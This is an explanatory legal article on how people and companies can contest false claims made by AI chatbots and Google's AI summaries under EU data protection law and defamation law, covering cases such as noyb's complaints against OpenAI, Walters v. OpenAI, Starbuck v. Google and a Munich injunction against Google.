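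Companies and charities don't have these rights, because EU data protection law covers only people. They must rely on national law, which varies. German courts require a search engine to act only once someone has reported an obvious violation. In 2009 an English judge ruled that Google was not the publisher of search extracts that attached words such as "scam" to a company's services, and so was not liable even after a complaint. Binns and Edwards doubt that this would still hold, because the Court of Appeal later found that Google could become the publisher of material it hosted once it knew about it. In the United States, Section 230 protects platforms almost completely from claims over what their users post, so the target of a false Reddit comment can usually sue only the person who wrote it.

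### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations that decide why and how to process information about identifiable people. Article 5 requires them to keep that information accurate, Article 16 gives people the right to have errors corrected, and Article 17 the right to have the information erased in certain cases. People can complain to a regulator instead of paying for a lawsuit. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

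noyb has used the accuracy rule against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, as Heise reports. In March 2025 noyb filed the complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely called a child murderer. It wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. noyb's lawyer argued that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may not be true.

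Neither complaint is known to have led to a decision. Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads the Holmen case. In about November 2026, noyb's case page listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. The birth-date complaint reached the Irish regulator's complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as pending late that year.

Italy's regulator briefly banned ChatGPT in April 2023, partly because of inaccurate personal data. A joint task force of European regulators has since leaned towards milder measures, such as telling users that ChatGPT's text may be biased or made up.

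After ChatGPT told people that the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff was dead, he asked OpenAI to erase his data. By his account, the company added a filter that stopped ChatGPT from responding to prompts that mentioned him. He considered this inadequate and demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and all training data about him, which it does not seem to have done. Filtering a name also hides true information about the person.

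### Whether the law reaches the weights

How much more a company must do depends on whether a model's weights count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that they do not. In the paper's example, a model trained on the sentence "Mia Müller has lied" contains only fragments such as "M", "ia" and "Mü", and numbers that reflect which fragments tend to occur together. On this view, training removes the text's link to any particular person. OpenAI similarly argues that its models do not store copies of what they learn from. If this is right, people can demand changes to the training data, and presumably to a false answer, but not to the model itself.

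Binns and Edwards disagree, pointing out that GPT-4 treats "Müller" as a single token. More importantly, a model can use the surrounding words to distinguish people with the same surname, such as the footballers Thomas and Gerd Müller. Turning text into numbers does not remove personal information either, since every computer file consists of numbers. Even an encrypted file is still personal data for a company that holds the key. They also cite work by Meng and colleagues on where a model stores facts.

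The results of knowledge editing support Binns and Edwards on the technical point, but Binns and Edwards concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence. If a model calls Mia Müller a liar only because her first name and surname appeared near lies in texts about other people, the accusation does not come from information about her. Most of ChatGPT's story about Holmen may be of this kind, although it got some details about him right. The people models invent the most about could therefore have the weakest claim to a change in the weights.

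Even if the law covers the weights, a regulator would have to decide how much correction is reasonable. Binns and Edwards suggest weighing the costs and side effects of changing a model against the seriousness of the false claim. By that test, Holmen would be entitled to a more thorough correction than someone whose birthday the model got wrong.

### What a defamation claim must show

Defamation law is open to companies as well as people, but claimants have to prove more. In Delaware, where the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, a claimant must show that:

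- the statement is defamatory, meaning that it tends to damage a reputation;
- somebody else received it;
- it was about the claimant;
- the recipient would understand it as defamatory;
- it caused injury, though the law presumes this for some kinds of accusation.

An American public figure must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lawyers call this actual malice. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

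That is hard to do when nobody at the company has read the statement. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. Adams (2026), the judge in Starbuck's case, explains that the evidence showed the journalist had been warned about errors and did not support the claim that a reasonable reader would have believed the answer. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product made things up and still marketed it as a research tool, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

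Starbuck alleges that Google's AI products falsely accused him of sexual assault, of shooting a man and of involvement in the Capitol riot of January 2021, and that they invented sources. He first complained to Google on X in December 2023, then wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in the lawsuit date from after those letters. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not said who received the statements and that its warnings to users counted against a finding of malice. Adams denied the request on 24 July 2026.

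The ruling does not establish that Google defamed Starbuck. At this stage a Delaware judge must let a claim proceed if it could possibly succeed, and some of his evidence is weak. His figure of 2,843,917 users who received false statements comes from Google's AI, and so does the supposed admission of a deliberate bias against people like him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the same software he accused of constantly making things up. Judge Adams left open whether the AI's statements about itself can be believed, and what effect the warnings have, until both sides have gathered evidence.

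A business may find it easier to show injury. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Minnesota solar contractor Wolf River Electric noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had seen claims on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and says that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim. As of December 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether Google defamed the company.

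### German rulings on AI summaries

The clearest success for claimants so far came in Munich. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a German publisher's name with the word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview described the publisher as luring customers into subscription traps, citing a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, and Google told them to use an online form. They did, but a similar summary appeared on 10 February. On 28 May Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims about the publisher and one of its subsidiaries, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

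Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because it organised the material in new words and made connections found on none of the linked pages. Newspaper publishers are liable for their headlines, even though many people read only those and not the articles. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

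The court also rejected the argument that checking was impractical, since Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting their owners. It gave free expression little weight because an algorithm produced the text, which did not express anyone's conviction. American courts have sometimes protected search results as speech. Binns and Edwards argue that if automated text counts as speech for that purpose, it should also be able to defame someone.

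By the time of the ruling, Google's search no longer showed the disputed text. The judges still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not made a binding promise and could not rule out that its software would produce the claims again. Unlike a quiet correction, an injunction gives the claimant the protection of a penalty if the error returns. The ruling is preliminary, and Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that Google said it would appeal. No appeal decision seems to have followed by December 2026.

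Two other German courts ruled for Google on different facts. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court refused plastic surgeons an injunction because it found the disputed summary was not false when read in full. The court accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary, according to PPC Land (2026). On 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected a perfume brand's complaint about summaries that listed cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that those summaries largely kept to the content of the linked results. The Berlin case concerned trade marks, so it is weak evidence of how the court would treat a false accusation.

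### Copied claims and invented ones

A person can act against a false page that a chatbot found by searching, but only the AI company can fix a claim that its model invented. The Munich court gave this as one reason for holding Google responsible, since the publisher could not have sued the linked sites over statements they never made.

A company has a stronger defence if its model repeated a real page than if it invented the claim, but it can still be liable. English law treats a person who repeats a libel much like its author. The Munich court also banned some claims that may have come from customer reviews, such as the claim that the publisher ignored letters, because Google had presented them as its own and could not show that they were true. In an American case, a company could argue that it had no reason to doubt a real page, whereas invented sources can be evidence of malice. Yet Walters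 lost even though ChatGPT had invented the accusation. For an American public figure, a precise written complaint may matter more than the origin of the error, because it helps to show that the company knew about the error.

People whom a chatbot confuses with a namesake usually can't have accurate articles about the other person removed. The Munich case is the closest to theirs because the law firm's article was about other companies. The court held that Google had to correct the mix-up. Ashley MacIsaac has dropped his suit, so it will not settle the question in Canada.

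The accuracy rule is probably the best option for people in the EU who are given a false byline or employer. Naming ArchZine as Kayser-Bril's employer is inaccurate whether or not a court would consider it damaging. A newspaper whose name appears on forged articles can't use that rule and would have to show harm to its reputation or misuse of its trade mark.
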